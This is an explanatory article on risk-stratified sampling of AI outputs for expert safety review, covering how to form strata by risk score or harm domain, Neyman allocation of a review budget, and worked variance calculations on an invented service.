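# Stratified sampling of AI outputs by risk for expert review

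## What is risk-stratified review, and why not review outputs at random?

Risk-stratified review is a method for checking an AI model's outputs when experts can read only a small share of them. A team first sorts the outputs into groups by how likely each one is to be harmful, usually with a score from an automatic classifier. Experts then read a random sample from every group, with a larger fraction from the risky groups than from the safe ones. The team then reweights the findings to represent all the outputs. Statisticians developed the underlying methods for censuses and household surveys in the early twentieth century, and social networks later used the same ideas to estimate how much harmful content their users see.

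Risk-stratified review addresses a problem of scale. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). For the mental health work described in its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, and the psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed a little over 1,800 responses. The messages that most need their judgment are also rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% possible signs of psychosis or mania. A psychiatrist who read 2,000 messages drawn at random would expect to find one with signs of suicidal thinking, and bad answers to such messages must be rarer still.

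### What the reviews are for

Here, an output is anything a reviewer could judge as one unit, whether a single response, a whole conversation, or an agent's record of actions. A failure is an output that the expert reviewer would judge harmful or unacceptable. Experts do not always agree (OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time), but for now we treat the expert's verdict as correct to keep the arithmetic simple.

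Teams review outputs largely to estimate prevalence, the share of all outputs that are failures, and to see whether it rose or fell after the last update. But reviews also find cases that engineers can fix, and each verdict is a label that a team can use in training. A sample that suits one of these purposes may suit another badly. For this reason, *ARCHER* (2026), a paper on teaching small language models to reason, uses two samples of answers to school mathematics problems. One is a random sample for estimating how common each error is. The other is drawn from answers grouped by correctness, whether the problem called for a tool, and length of reasoning, and is used to study the errors and debug the training signal.

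When reviewed outputs are used to train an automatic grader, the mix of failures can matter as well as their number. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a grader for the psychological safety of chatbots, trained on labels that psychologists had corrected. Failures made up only about 17% of the items, so the developers at first repeated every failure three times in the training data. But nearly all the failures involved two of the grading scales, advice and boundaries, and the grader learned to fail outputs on those two indiscriminately. It improved once the developers repeated only the rarer kinds of failure.

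### The random baseline

The natural starting point is a simple random sample, in which every output has the same chance of review. To draw one, the team needs a sampling frame, which is a list of the outputs it can choose from. Outputs missing from the frame, such as conversations that users have deleted, can't be selected, however carefully the team draws the sample. *Statistical Standards*, from the US National Center for Education Statistics, calls this noncoverage.

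A simple random sample is the most basic kind of probability sample. Under Statistics Canada's *Sampling* guidelines, every unit in a probability sample must have a known and positive chance of inclusion. Risk-stratified review depends on the fact that these chances need not be equal.

How far to trust an estimate from such a sample depends on its bias and its standard error. An estimate is biased if its average over many repetitions of the sampling would differ from the true value. The standard error of an unbiased estimate is its typical distance from the true value over those repetitions. The failure rate in a simple random sample is an unbiased estimate of prevalence, but when failures are rare, its standard error is large relative to the prevalence.

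An invented example shows the size of the problem, and the same numbers are used from here on. A service produces one million outputs a week, and its review budget, the number of expert reviews it can pay for, is 2,000. A classifier gives every output a risk score, which the team uses to sort the outputs into three strata, non-overlapping groups that together cover the whole frame. The table shows the true failure rates, which the team would not know in practice, and the average results of reviewing 2,000 outputs chosen at random.

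| Stratum | Outputs | Failure rate | Failures | Random reviews landing there | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Medium risk | 90,000 | 1% | 900 | 180 | 1.8 |
| Low risk | 900,000 | 0.05% | 450 | 1,800 | 0.9 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.335% | 3,350 | 2,000 | 6.7 |

The experts find about 7 of the 3,350 failures. Nine tenths of their reading goes to the low-risk stratum, where it yields less than one failure a week. The standard error follows from the usual formula for a proportion, with *p* the prevalence and *n* the number of reviews:

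√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.00335 × 0.99665 / 2,000) ≈ 0.00129

That is 0.129 percentage points, more than a third of the 0.335% the team set out to measure. Even if the model did not change, reviewers would find three or fewer failures in about one week in ten, for an estimate of at most 0.15%, and eleven or more in about one week in thirteen, for an estimate of at least 0.55%. A manager comparing two such weeks could easily conclude that the model had become several times more dangerous.

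Reviewing more random outputs would improve the estimate, but slowly. When failures are rare, the standard error as a fraction of the prevalence is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures found. To reduce this fraction to a tenth, the experts would have to find about 100 failures, which takes some 30,000 random reviews a week, fifteen times the budget. If failures were ten times rarer, they would need 300,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) states the same rule, that the number of labels needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate, and gives an example. A small random sample from two versions of a model produced only upper limits on their failure rates, so it could not show whether fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) had made failures rarer. Only a much larger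 and more expensive sample showed that it had.

Random sampling also selects few items from small groups. Statistics Canada's *3.2 Sampling* gives the example of a survey of 25,000 Canadian high school students, which would include only a little over 100 from Prince Edward Island, too few for a detailed analysis of the province. The high-risk stratum in the invented service has the same problem, since it receives only 20 reviews even though it holds most of the failures.

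### Why not read only what the classifier flags?

Suppose the team instead spends all 2,000 reviews on flagged outputs, which here make up the high-risk stratum. The experts now find about 400 failures a week, up from 7. If the team only wants cases to fix, few approaches would work better.

The queue is close to useless for measuring the overall failure rate. Its failure rate is 20%, sixty times the rate across all outputs. The other 1,350 failures, 40% of the total, are in strata that nobody reviews. If the failure rate among low-risk outputs doubled, the service would produce 450 more failures a week, but the queue would look the same.

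Facebook met this difficulty with hate speech. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user complained, but conceded that this rate does not show what the company is missing. The company preferred to track prevalence, which its staff measured by sampling the content that people saw and labelling how much of it broke the rules (Facebook, 2019). This meant that content nobody had detected or reported also counted. Meta, the parent company, said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had begun using AI to help with the measurement. Facebook's prevalence is a share of views, so a post with a million views counts a million times. For a chatbot, where most responses have one reader, it is simpler to count each output once.

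User reports are no better a guide to prevalence than classifier flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the prevalence of such content every day. These estimates correlated only weakly with user reports that moderators had confirmed. Pinterest uses risk scores to choose its sample, because a plain random sample would contain too few violations. But the scores only raise or lower an item's chance of selection, so any item can be selected, even one with a low score or none.

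A stratified sample works on the same principle. The team sets a quota of reviews for each stratum and draws that many outputs from it at random. The classifier must first score every output in the frame so that the team can sort them into strata. High-risk outputs can have a far greater chance of review than low-risk ones, but because the team set those chances, it can correct for the imbalance afterwards by weighting each reviewed output by the number of outputs it represents. In *Boundaries of Statistical Inference* (posted online in 2020), the statistician W. Edwards Deming illustrates this with a container of apples. A buyer who looks only at the top layer may be misled if the grocer put the best apples there. A sampler can divide the container into layers, mix the apples within each, and take some from every layer. Reviewing only the flagged queue has the same problem as looking only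 at the top layer, except that it over-represents the worst outputs instead of the best.

Correcting for the over-sampling of risky outputs can change the estimated error rate substantially. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) applies risk-stratified review to 46,479 machine translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture. A panel of language models, standing in for human experts, labelled 3,000 of them, with the riskiest passages deliberately over-represented. The panel found major errors in 28.0% of the labelled translations in the very-high-risk stratum and in 6.9% of all 3,000. After weighting each stratum by its real size, the estimate for the whole corpus was 2.9%, with a 95% interval of 2.3% to 3.5%. The raw 6.9% can't be used as an estimate for the corpus because it mostly reflected how many risky passages the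 researchers had chosen to include.

### Neyman against the representative sample

A third way to choose what to read is to pick cases that look typical. Statisticians once took this approach seriously. In 1895 Anders Kiaer, the founder of Norway's statistical office, argued for studying a part of the population chosen to reflect the whole in miniature. According to *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling* (Brewer, 2014), his critics believed that only a complete census could give useful information. By 1925 the International Statistical Institute had accepted sampling, but it let investigators either draw samples at random or select them purposively so that known averages in the sample matched those of the population.

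The Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani soon tested purposive selection on Italy's 1921 census. The authorities were about to destroy the original sheets and wanted to keep about 15% of them for future research. Gini and Galvani picked 29 of the country's 214 districts to match the national averages of seven characteristics. The sample matched those averages well, but it often matched poorly on other characteristics, and the spread of values was off even for some of the seven.

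Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, built a general argument around this case. An estimate from a purposive sample is sound only if the characteristics used for matching are related in a particular way to the thing being measured, and checking this requires the extensive enquiry that the sample was supposed to replace. Neyman attributed any excellent results such a sample may give to "the uncontrollable intuition of the investigator and good luck". Random draws within strata need no such assumption. The sampler can work out how large the error is likely to be whatever the population looks like, and Neyman concluded that stratified random sampling was the only method he could recommend for general use. Arthur Bowley, the leading British authority on sampling, however, asked whether Neyman's new confidence intervals were a "confidence trick". There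 was less to dispute about the choice of districts, and Gini and Galvani themselves admitted that something had gone wrong.

The same lesson applies to a folder of "typical" conversations that a team has assembled by hand. The folder may match the service's traffic in language, topic and length but still misrepresent its failures, and the team couldn't detect the error from the folder alone.

Neyman's paper also gave a formula for the best quotas, now known as Neyman allocation, whereas Bowley had considered only stratified samples that took the same percentage from every stratum. Neyman's example was a survey of Polish workers, who might make up 60% of the people in one stratum and 5% in another. He thought it unreasonable to sample both at the same rate. He wrote that one might even think of leaving out the second stratum, but he doubted that this was always wise, since a large stratum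 with few workers per district could hold as many workers in total as the first, and they might live quite differently. The low-risk stratum of the invented service is similar. Its failures are very sparse, but there are 450 of them a week, and the classifier scored them all as low risk.

Suppose the service sets quotas of 1,000 reviews for the high-risk stratum and 500 for each of the others. The experts would then read about 205 failures a week, roughly thirty times as many as under random review. The standard error of the prevalence estimate would fall much less, from 0.129 to about 0.10 percentage points. The estimate would still be unbiased, but in more than three weeks out of four the experts would see none of the 450 low-risk failures. Whether the estimate is right and which failures the experts see are therefore separate questions.

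## How should outputs be divided into strata?

The invented service sorted its outputs by risk score, but it could have used topic, language or source product instead. Whichever the team picks, each output must fall into exactly one stratum. Cochran (1977) writes in *Sampling Techniques* that the sampler must also know the size of each stratum to get the full benefit of stratification.

The team must know the value of the dividing variable for every output before review starts. The language of a conversation usually works because software can detect it automatically, but the kind of harm that an expert identifies is known only for outputs an expert has read. A team that wants strata by kind of harm therefore needs a classifier to predict each output's topic. The classifier will fail to place some outputs, and these need a stratum too. *EvoCowork* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark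 of office tasks for AI agents, describes a human check on an automatic sorting of the agents' errors into seven categories. The sample had 20 cases from each category and another 20 that had matched no rule.

Failure rates should also differ between strata. If they are all the same, the estimate is still unbiased but no more precise than one from a simple random sample.

### Variance within and between strata

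Give each output the value 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it is not. The variance of these values over all outputs is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the prevalence, and it splits exactly into two parts:

*p*(1 − *p*) = Σ *W*ₕ*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) + Σ *W*ₕ(*p*ₕ − *p*)²

Here *W*ₕ is the share of all outputs in stratum *h*, and *p*ₕ is the failure rate in that stratum. The first sum is the variance within strata and the second is the variance between them.

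Both parts add to the error of a simple random sample. Such a sample might happen to include 25 high-risk outputs one week and 15 the next, and the estimate would move with them. Fixed quotas prevent this. If the team reviews the same percentage of every stratum, an arrangement called proportional allocation, only the variance within strata contributes to the standard error. For the invented service, the split looks like this:

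| Stratum | Share of outputs | Failure rate | Variance within | Variance between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1% | 20% | 0.001600 | 0.000387 |
| Medium risk | 9% | 1% | 0.000891 | 0.000004 |
| Low risk | 90% | 0.05% | 0.000450 | 0.000007 |
| All | 100% | 0.335% | 0.002941 | 0.000398 |

Only 12% of the variance lies between the strata, so proportional allocation would lower the standard error from 0.129 to 0.121 percentage points. That is a small gain given how well the classifier separates outputs.

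Stratification often helps much more in surveys of other things. Cochran estimates the total population of 64 large American cities in 1930 from a sample of 24. Putting the 16 largest cities in one stratum and the other 48 in a second, and sampling both at the same rate, cuts the standard error from 2.37 million people to 1.37 million. About two thirds of the variance lies between the strata. Cities of similar rank have similar populations, but each output in the high-risk stratum either fails or doesn't, so with a 20% chance of failure the results within that stratum still vary a lot.

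When failures are rare, most of the gain in precision has to come from reviewing some strata more heavily than others. Differences in failure rate still matter, because without them the team would have no statistical reason to review one stratum more heavily than another.

### Harm domain, user context or risk score?

Most variables a team might use to define strata describe the output's subject, the user and setting, or the estimated chance of failure.

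| Variable | Cost to obtain | What it separates well | Reporting need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm domain, such as self-harm, biology or fraud | A topic classifier run on every output | Subjects that need different experts | A failure rate for each kind of harm |
| User context, such as age group, product, language or length of conversation | Little if the logs hold it, more if the team has to estimate it, as with age | Groups of users and settings | Comparisons between groups |
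| Risk score | A classifier or judge model run on every output | Likely failures from unlikely ones | An accurate overall prevalence |

Dividing by harm domain is often the practical choice, because a biologist and a suicide-prevention specialist can't do each other's reviews. Separate quotas also ensure that each domain gets enough reviews for its own estimate. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), a study of safety failures when a model has to answer multiple-choice questions, checks its automatic judge against people on 300 outputs, 60 from each of five harm categories. The sample is half Chinese and half English. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) looks for add-on skills for AI agents that become dangerous in combination. Its automatic search flagged 47,075 candidates, and people checked 20 for each of ten forbidden patterns. Equal quotas are good for comparing categories, but an overall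 rate would need to weight each category by its real size. In the second study, that rate would still describe only what the search had flagged.

User context is usually the easiest information to get, but stratifying by it may do little to make the overall estimate more precise. Suppose 800,000 of the service's outputs are in English and fail at a rate of 0.3%, and the other 200,000 fail at 0.475%. That gap would be well worth reporting, but less than 0.02% of the total variance lies between the two groups, so proportional allocation by language would barely change the standard error. The reason to stratify by language is to guarantee speakers of other languages a fixed number of reviews. Conversation length may separate failures better if the conversation is the unit of review, since a long one gives the model more chances to fail.

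Risk scores are better at separating failures, though the good ones can be expensive. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* compared several on translations from Pali. The cheapest needed only the source passage and measured how rare and unformulaic it was. Unusual passages failed more often, but this score missed many errors specific to one translation. Measuring disagreement between translations meant paying for several translations of each passage, and the best score needed further calls to a panel of judge models. The tenth of translations that this panel rated riskiest contained 81.6% of the major errors in the labelled sample. The judges were generally regarded as stronger models than the translators, and judges of the translators' own class did clearly worse. The stronger panel's scores were also the best signal when the researcher checked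 them against 500 translations judged by hand.

For a service with a million outputs a week, running a strong judge on every output may cost too much. The team could run a cheap classifier on everything and send only the more suspicious outputs to the judge. The design stays valid as long as the outputs the judge never scored have their own stratum and experts review some of them.

Strata can also differ in how reliable the automatic judge is. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers ratings of empathic communication, where a judge model may predict expert ratings well on some dimensions and badly on others. Treating each dimension as a stratum lets investigators assign fewer human reviews where the judge is reliable. The savings are largest when the judge's accuracy varies widely across dimensions.

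### Outputs that belong to two harm domains

A conversation in which a distressed user asks about the lethal dose of a medicine involves both self-harm and drugs. If the team puts it in both strata, they count it twice, and the stratum sizes add up to more than the number of outputs.

The simplest remedy is a fixed order of priority. Suppose the topic classifier marks 6,000 outputs as self-harm and 5,000 as drugs, with 1,000 outputs marked as both. If self-harm takes priority, its stratum holds 6,000 outputs and the drugs stratum holds the remaining 4,000. The team keeps the second mark because the drugs stratum no longer covers every output about drugs. If the team reviews 300 outputs from the self-harm stratum, about 50 will carry both marks. A failure rate for drugs has to include those 50, weighted for the rate at which the team sampled the self-harm stratum. Leaving them out would probably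 make the figure too low, since conversations that touch on both subjects are likely to be among the hardest to answer well.

The team could instead put each output in the domain where the classifier gives it the higher score, which works the same way if the team fixes the rule before sampling. It could also put outputs marked for both domains in a separate stratum. That is sensible for two domains, but ten domains could produce up to 1,024 strata, one for each combination of marks, including no marks.

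Another way to keep strata from overlapping is to change the unit of review. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, each unit is a pair of skills together with one forbidden pattern, so it belongs to exactly one pattern even if the same pair also matches others. The resulting rate describes combinations of pairs and patterns, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of pairs that are dangerous.

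These rules only determine which stratum an output goes into before review, and the experts can still record every harm they see. In the error-category review that Liu and colleagues describe, each reviewer names one primary category and lists any others that fit. Harms that fit none of the domains end up in the "other" stratum, so it needs a quota too.

### Crossing variables

A manager may want failure rates for every combination of domain, language and risk level. Ten domains, five languages and three risk levels make 150 cells. A weekly budget of 2,000 reviews gives each cell about 13. In a cell with a failure rate of 1%, the experts would find about one failure every seven or eight weeks. Splitting each cell into four age groups makes 600 cells with about three reviews each. Cochran notes that the usual formula for the standard error needs at least two units from every stratum, which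 would take 1,200 of the 2,000 reviews.

In *EvoCowork*, Liu and colleagues tested whether automatic scores agreed with human readers. They crossed four types of office task with four levels of difficulty and four bands of automatic score, for up to 64 cells. They drew 240 outputs from 1,440, fewer than four per cell on average, with at least two from every non-empty score band. They kept outputs with a score of zero in the sample because a mistake by the automatic judge matters most there. This design spreads the reviews well, but no cell has enough to estimate its own rate, and the paper reports agreement by type of task.

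Crossing variables only where failures are concentrated requires fewer strata. The hypothetical service could divide its high-risk stratum into ten domains and leave the other two strata whole, for 12 strata in all. It would then have to base its breakdown by language on whatever reviews happened to fall in each language, which is acceptable for languages with many outputs but useless for those with few.

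### Cutting a score into bins

A risk score is a number, so the team has to choose where one stratum ends and the next begins. Equal-width bins divide the score's range into equal parts, and equal-count bins each hold the same number of outputs. The Dalenius-Hodges rule, published in 1959 and still widely used, is a compromise between the two.

Hedlin (2000), in *A Procedure for Stratification by an Extended Ekman Rule*, describes the steps. The team divides the range into many narrow intervals, counts the outputs in each, and takes the square root of each count. It then joins neighbouring intervals into strata so that the square roots in each stratum add up to about the same total. Suppose the scores of the invented service, in nine equal intervals, are distributed as follows:

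| Interval | Outputs | Square root | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest scores) | 640,000 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 211,600 | 460 | 1,260 |
| 3 | 48,400 | 220 | 1,480 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 200 | 1,680 |
| 5 | 40,000 | 200 | 1,880 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,980 |
| 7 | 6,400 | 80 | 2,060 |
| 8 | 2,500 | 50 | 2,110 |
| 9 (highest scores) | 1,100 | 33 | 2,143 |

For three strata, each should total about 2,143 / 3 ≈ 714, so the cuts should fall near running totals of 714 and 1,429. The nearest available values are 800 and 1,480, so the first stratum is interval 1, the second is intervals 2 and 3, and the third is everything from interval 4 up.

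The low, medium and high strata used so far are the equal-width bins of the same scores, with three intervals in each. The three rules give quite different results:

| Rule | Outputs per stratum, lowest scores first | Failure rate in top stratum | Share of variance between strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width | 900,000; 90,000; 10,000 | 20% | 12% |
| Dalenius-Hodges | 640,000; 260,000; 100,000 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
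| Equal count | 333,333 in each | about 0.9% | about 0.5% |

Equal-count bins do worst here because they use two of the three strata for outputs that rarely fail, and they mix the dangerous outputs with more than 200,000 safe ones. However, they have outperformed equal-width bins in at least one experiment.

The Dalenius-Hodges rule also does worse than equal width in this example. It is meant for use with Neyman allocation, which narrows the gap. With the best quotas for each set of strata, the standard error is about 0.08 percentage points under Dalenius-Hodges and 0.074 under equal width. The rule also assumes that the variable used for sorting equals the one being measured, which Hedlin calls unrealistic. That assumption is tolerable when a statistical office sorts firms by last year's turnover to estimate this year's, but a risk score is a much looser guide to a yes-or-no verdict. Because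 the rule uses only the number of outputs with each score, it doesn't account for failures becoming far more common above interval 6. A team with some past reviews can estimate the failure rate at each score and put a cut where the rate jumps.

The cuts also depend on how many narrow intervals the team starts with, and no theory gives the best number. Hedlin thinks this may not matter much in practice, because the variance usually changes little when a boundary moves slightly from its best position. He prefers a rule by Ekman, also from 1959. It multiplies the number of outputs in each stratum by its width and sets the cuts to make these products equal. In the example above, it picks the same cuts as Dalenius-Hodges, with products of 640,000, 520,000 and 600,000.

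### How much do good strata save?

The figures above are invented, as is the classifier they depend on, but Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on real data in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. They estimated how accurately CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, labels images, without checking every label. They predicted the chance that each label was correct, then used these predictions to form ten strata with k-means, an algorithm that groups values so that each lies close to its group's average. They proved that if the predicted chances are accurate, this grouping gives the smallest error that proportional allocation can achieve.

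Their headline results are label savings of about fivefold on Stanford Cars (car photographs), about tenfold on CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles), and none on DMLab Frames (scenes from a simulated environment). Their detailed results show smaller savings on the first two. The best stratified design had 0.23 times the mean squared error of random sampling on Stanford Cars and 0.20 times on CIFAR-10, equivalent to label savings of a little over fourfold and about fivefold. Those designs used Neyman allocation. With proportional allocation, the savings were about threefold on Stanford Cars and 2.6-fold on CIFAR-10.

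The reduction in error depended mostly on which variable was used to divide the images. With proportional allocation, grouping images by appearance reduced the error to 0.98 times that of random sampling for Stanford Cars and 0.95 times for CIFAR-10. Grouping by the model's own confidence reduced it to 0.69 and 0.74, and grouping by the confidence of a larger, more accurate model reduced it to 0.34 and 0.41. Appearance is to images roughly what topic is to conversations, so these results suggest that stratifying by harm domain alone may not add much precision. On DMLab Frames, the predicted chances of being correct were much the same for right and wrong answers, so dividing the images by those predictions could not have helped.

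Two things limit these savings in safety review. CLIP makes mistakes often on many of the datasets, while the failures that safety teams look for may occur once in several hundred outputs, and proportional allocation gains much less when failures are rare. The predictions also become less useful when the data change. Fogliato and colleagues found smaller gains on images unlike those used in training, and on one such set of wildlife photographs, Neyman allocation often did worse than random sampling. A new model version or a new group of users could make a risk score less useful in the same way.

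Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues studied a task closer to expert review in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*. A language model graded how relevant documents were to search queries, and the researchers estimated how far its grades were from human ones on average. They simulated the review with three language models on three collections that already had human grades. At each step, the procedure picked a stratum with probability proportional to its size, drew one judgment from it at random, and looked up the human grade. It stopped when the 95% confidence interval extended no more than 0.05 on either side of the estimate.

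The language model's grade was the best single variable for forming strata. It predicted the model's mistakes better than the model's confidence did, since the models tended to err on particular grades. Strata based on the grade alone cut the number of human judgments by between 12% and 76%, depending on the model and the collection. Adding the probability that the model assigned to its grade raised the largest reduction to 86% (115 judgments instead of 824). A safety team that already runs an automatic judge has a verdict for every output and can use those verdicts as strata without extra work.

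### How many strata?

Fogliato and colleagues advise practitioners who use proportional allocation to form as many strata as they can. Each split can move some variance from within strata to between them, but the gains shrink quickly. Suppose the failure rate in the invented service rises from 12.5% in interval 7 to 30% in interval 8 and 41% in interval 9. Splitting the high-risk stratum into these three intervals would raise the share of variance between strata from 12% to 15%. If the rate also rises within the medium-risk stratum, from 0.6% to 2.2%, splitting the medium- and low-risk strata in the same way would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. Once the outputs in a stratum all have about the same chance of failure, splitting it further doesn't help predict which of them will fail.

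Adding strata also has a drawback, because each one needs its own reviews. With one collection and one model, Merlo and colleagues needed 818 human judgments with five strata, 879 with seven and 839 with eight. These are averages over only ten runs, so some of the difference may be chance, but using more than five strata showed no benefit.

Very unequal strata caused more trouble when the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In one collection, the language models had graded over 85% of the documents as irrelevant, so most of them fell into a single stratum. Calculating kappa requires a fair number of judgments from every stratum, including the small ones, but the procedure sampled each stratum only in proportion to its size. With one of the models, random sampling reached the required precision after 1,298 judgments, while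 stratified sampling took 1,782 with three strata and 3,025 with two. The same strata had saved work when the researchers estimated the average error.

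## How does Neyman allocation divide the review budget?

Once the strata are fixed, the team has to decide how to divide its 2,000 reviews among them. Neyman allocation is the division that gives the estimate of overall prevalence the smallest possible standard error. To compute it, the team needs the number of outputs in each stratum and a measure of how much the experts' verdicts vary there. The Russian statistician Alexander Tschuprow published the same rule in 1923, eleven years before Neyman, so *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* (Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak, 2021) calls it Tchuprov-Neyman allocation.

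### The variance of a stratified estimate

To get the stratified estimate, the team multiplies the failure rate found in each stratum's sample by that stratum's share of all outputs, then adds up the results. The samples are drawn independently, so their variances add up too:

*V* = Σ *W*ₕ² × (1 − *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ) × *S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ

Here *N*ₕ is the number of outputs in stratum *h*, *W*ₕ is the stratum's share of all outputs, and *n*ₕ is its quota. *S*ₕ is the standard deviation of the 0-or-1 verdicts in the stratum. The standard error is the square root of *V*.

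The last factor, *S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ, is the ordinary variance of an average. The share is squared because an error in the low-risk failure rate changes the overall estimate by 90% of its size, while an error in the high-risk rate changes it by only 1%.

The middle factor is the finite-population correction. Reviewers never read the same output twice, so each review leaves fewer outputs whose results must be estimated. If they read a whole stratum, the factor is zero and that stratum adds no sampling error. For the invented service, which reviews 2,000 outputs in a million, the correction lowers the standard error by well under 1%.

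### From the variance to the quotas

Multiplying out the correction splits the variance into two sums:

*V* = Σ *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ − Σ *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*N*ₕ

The second sum doesn't contain the quotas, so the team only has to make the first as small as possible while keeping the total number of reviews at *n*. The usual tool for a minimum under such a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, which *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) also uses to derive Neyman's rule. The steps are short:

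1. Add the constraint to the first sum, multiplied by an unknown number λ: *L* = Σ *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ + λ(Σ *n*ₕ − *n*).
2. Differentiate with respect to each quota and set the result to zero: −*W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ² + λ = 0.
3. Solve for the quota: *n*ₕ = *W*ₕ*S*ₕ/√λ.
4. Add up the quotas, which must total *n*, to find the multiplier: √λ = Σ *W*ⱼ*S*ⱼ/*n*.
5. Put this back into step 3. Since *W*ₕ is *N*ₕ divided by the total number of outputs, that total cancels:

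*n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ*S*ₕ / Σ *N*ⱼ*S*ⱼ

This is a minimum because each extra review in a stratum removes less variance than the one before. In step 2, *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ² is roughly the variance that one more review in stratum *h* would remove, and at the best quotas it is the same in every stratum. If it were larger in one stratum than in another, the team could improve the estimate by moving a review to the stratum where it is larger.

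Neyman derived the rule by rearranging the variance into three terms, without using a Lagrange multiplier. Only one of the terms depends on how the sample is divided, and it is zero when the quotas are proportional to *N*ₕ*S*ₕ.

### The square-root rule

For a yes-or-no verdict, the standard deviation in a stratum is *S*ₕ = √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)), where *p*ₕ is the stratum's failure rate. When failures are rare, 1 − *p*ₕ is close to 1, so *S*ₕ is close to √*p*ₕ. The fraction of a stratum that experts should read is proportional to *S*ₕ. If failures are rare in two strata but 100 times as frequent in one as in the other, experts should read about 10 times as large a fraction of the first.

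| Stratum | Outputs (*N*ₕ) | *S*ₕ | *N*ₕ × *S*ₕ | Neyman quota | Fraction read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 10,000 | 0.400 | 4,000 | 242 | 2.4% |
| Medium risk | 90,000 | 0.0995 | 8,955 | 541 | 0.60% |
| Low risk | 900,000 | 0.0224 | 20,120 | 1,217 | 0.14% |
| All | 1,000,000 | | 33,075 | 2,000 | 0.20% |

High-risk outputs fail 400 times as often as low-risk ones, so the √*p* approximation implies that experts should read them at √400 = 20 times the rate. The experts read them at 18 times the rate because √*p* slightly overstates *S*ₕ when the failure rate is as high as 20%.

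Sampling each stratum in direct proportion to its failure rate gives an estimate no better than one from a simple random sample of the same size. Under this rule, a stratum with 400 times the failure rate of another is read at 400 times the rate. For the invented service, the quotas would be 1,194, 537 and 269. The experts would find about 244 failures a week, but the precision gained in the risky strata would be lost by reading too few outputs from the safe ones. This is true for any set of strata. If the quotas are proportional to *W*ₕ*p*ₕ, the variance (leaving out the finite-population correction) simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, the same formula as for random review.

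### Comparing the quotas

The next table compares these designs, each with 2,000 reviews. The last column gives the number of randomly sampled reviews that would produce the same standard error.

| Design | High / medium / low | Standard error (percentage points) | Failures found | Equivalent random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 20 / 180 / 1,800 | 0.129 | 7 | 2,000 |
| Proportional to outputs | 20 / 180 / 1,800 | 0.121 | 7 | 2,300 |
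| Proportional to failures | 1,194 / 537 / 269 | 0.129 | 244 | 2,000 |
| Equal | 667 / 667 / 666 | 0.087 | 140 | 4,400 |
| Neyman | 242 / 541 / 1,217 | 0.074 | 54 | 6,100 |

With Neyman quotas, the experts get the same precision from 2,000 reviews as they would from 6,100 random reviews, and they find eight times as many failures as random review would.

Neyman allocation still assigns 61% of the reviews to the low-risk stratum, where the experts will probably find no failures in more than half of all weeks. The stratum is so large that even a small uncertainty about its failure rate matters. If the rate were 0.15% instead of 0.05%, the service would produce 900 more failures a week, as many as the whole medium-risk stratum produces. Reviews that find no failures are the team's evidence that the rate isn't that high. But they are little use to anyone who wants cases to fix, and equal quotas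 find well over twice as many failures.

Both results assume that every failure counts equally. A team that weights failures by severity would need to use the standard deviation of the weighted verdicts instead.

### How much does a wrong split cost?

Equal quotas ignore both stratum size and risk, but their standard error is only 17% above the minimum. To reach that minimum, the team would need about 2,750 reviews with equal quotas and about 5,400 with quotas proportional to the number of outputs in each stratum.

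A simple formula gives the cost of any departure from the best quotas. Write *a*ₕ for the share of the budget that a stratum receives and *a*ₕ* for its share under Neyman allocation. Leaving out the finite-population correction again, the variance exceeds its minimum by the fraction

Σ (*a*ₕ − *a*ₕ*)²/*a*ₕ

Because the differences are squared, small ones have little effect. If the team rounds its quotas to 400, 600 and 1,000, the standard error rises from 0.074 to 0.076 percentage points. Most teams would accept that increase because the expected number of failures found also rises, from 54 to about 87.

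Because *a*ₕ is a divisor, giving a stratum too few reviews does much more harm than giving it too many. With quotas of 1,000, 900 and 100, the standard error would be about 0.20 percentage points, far worse than for a random sample. Neyman warned in 1934 that an investigator who adjusts the quotas wrongly can end up with a larger variance than under proportional sampling. He therefore advised proportional quotas whenever the investigator can't say in advance what the survey will measure.

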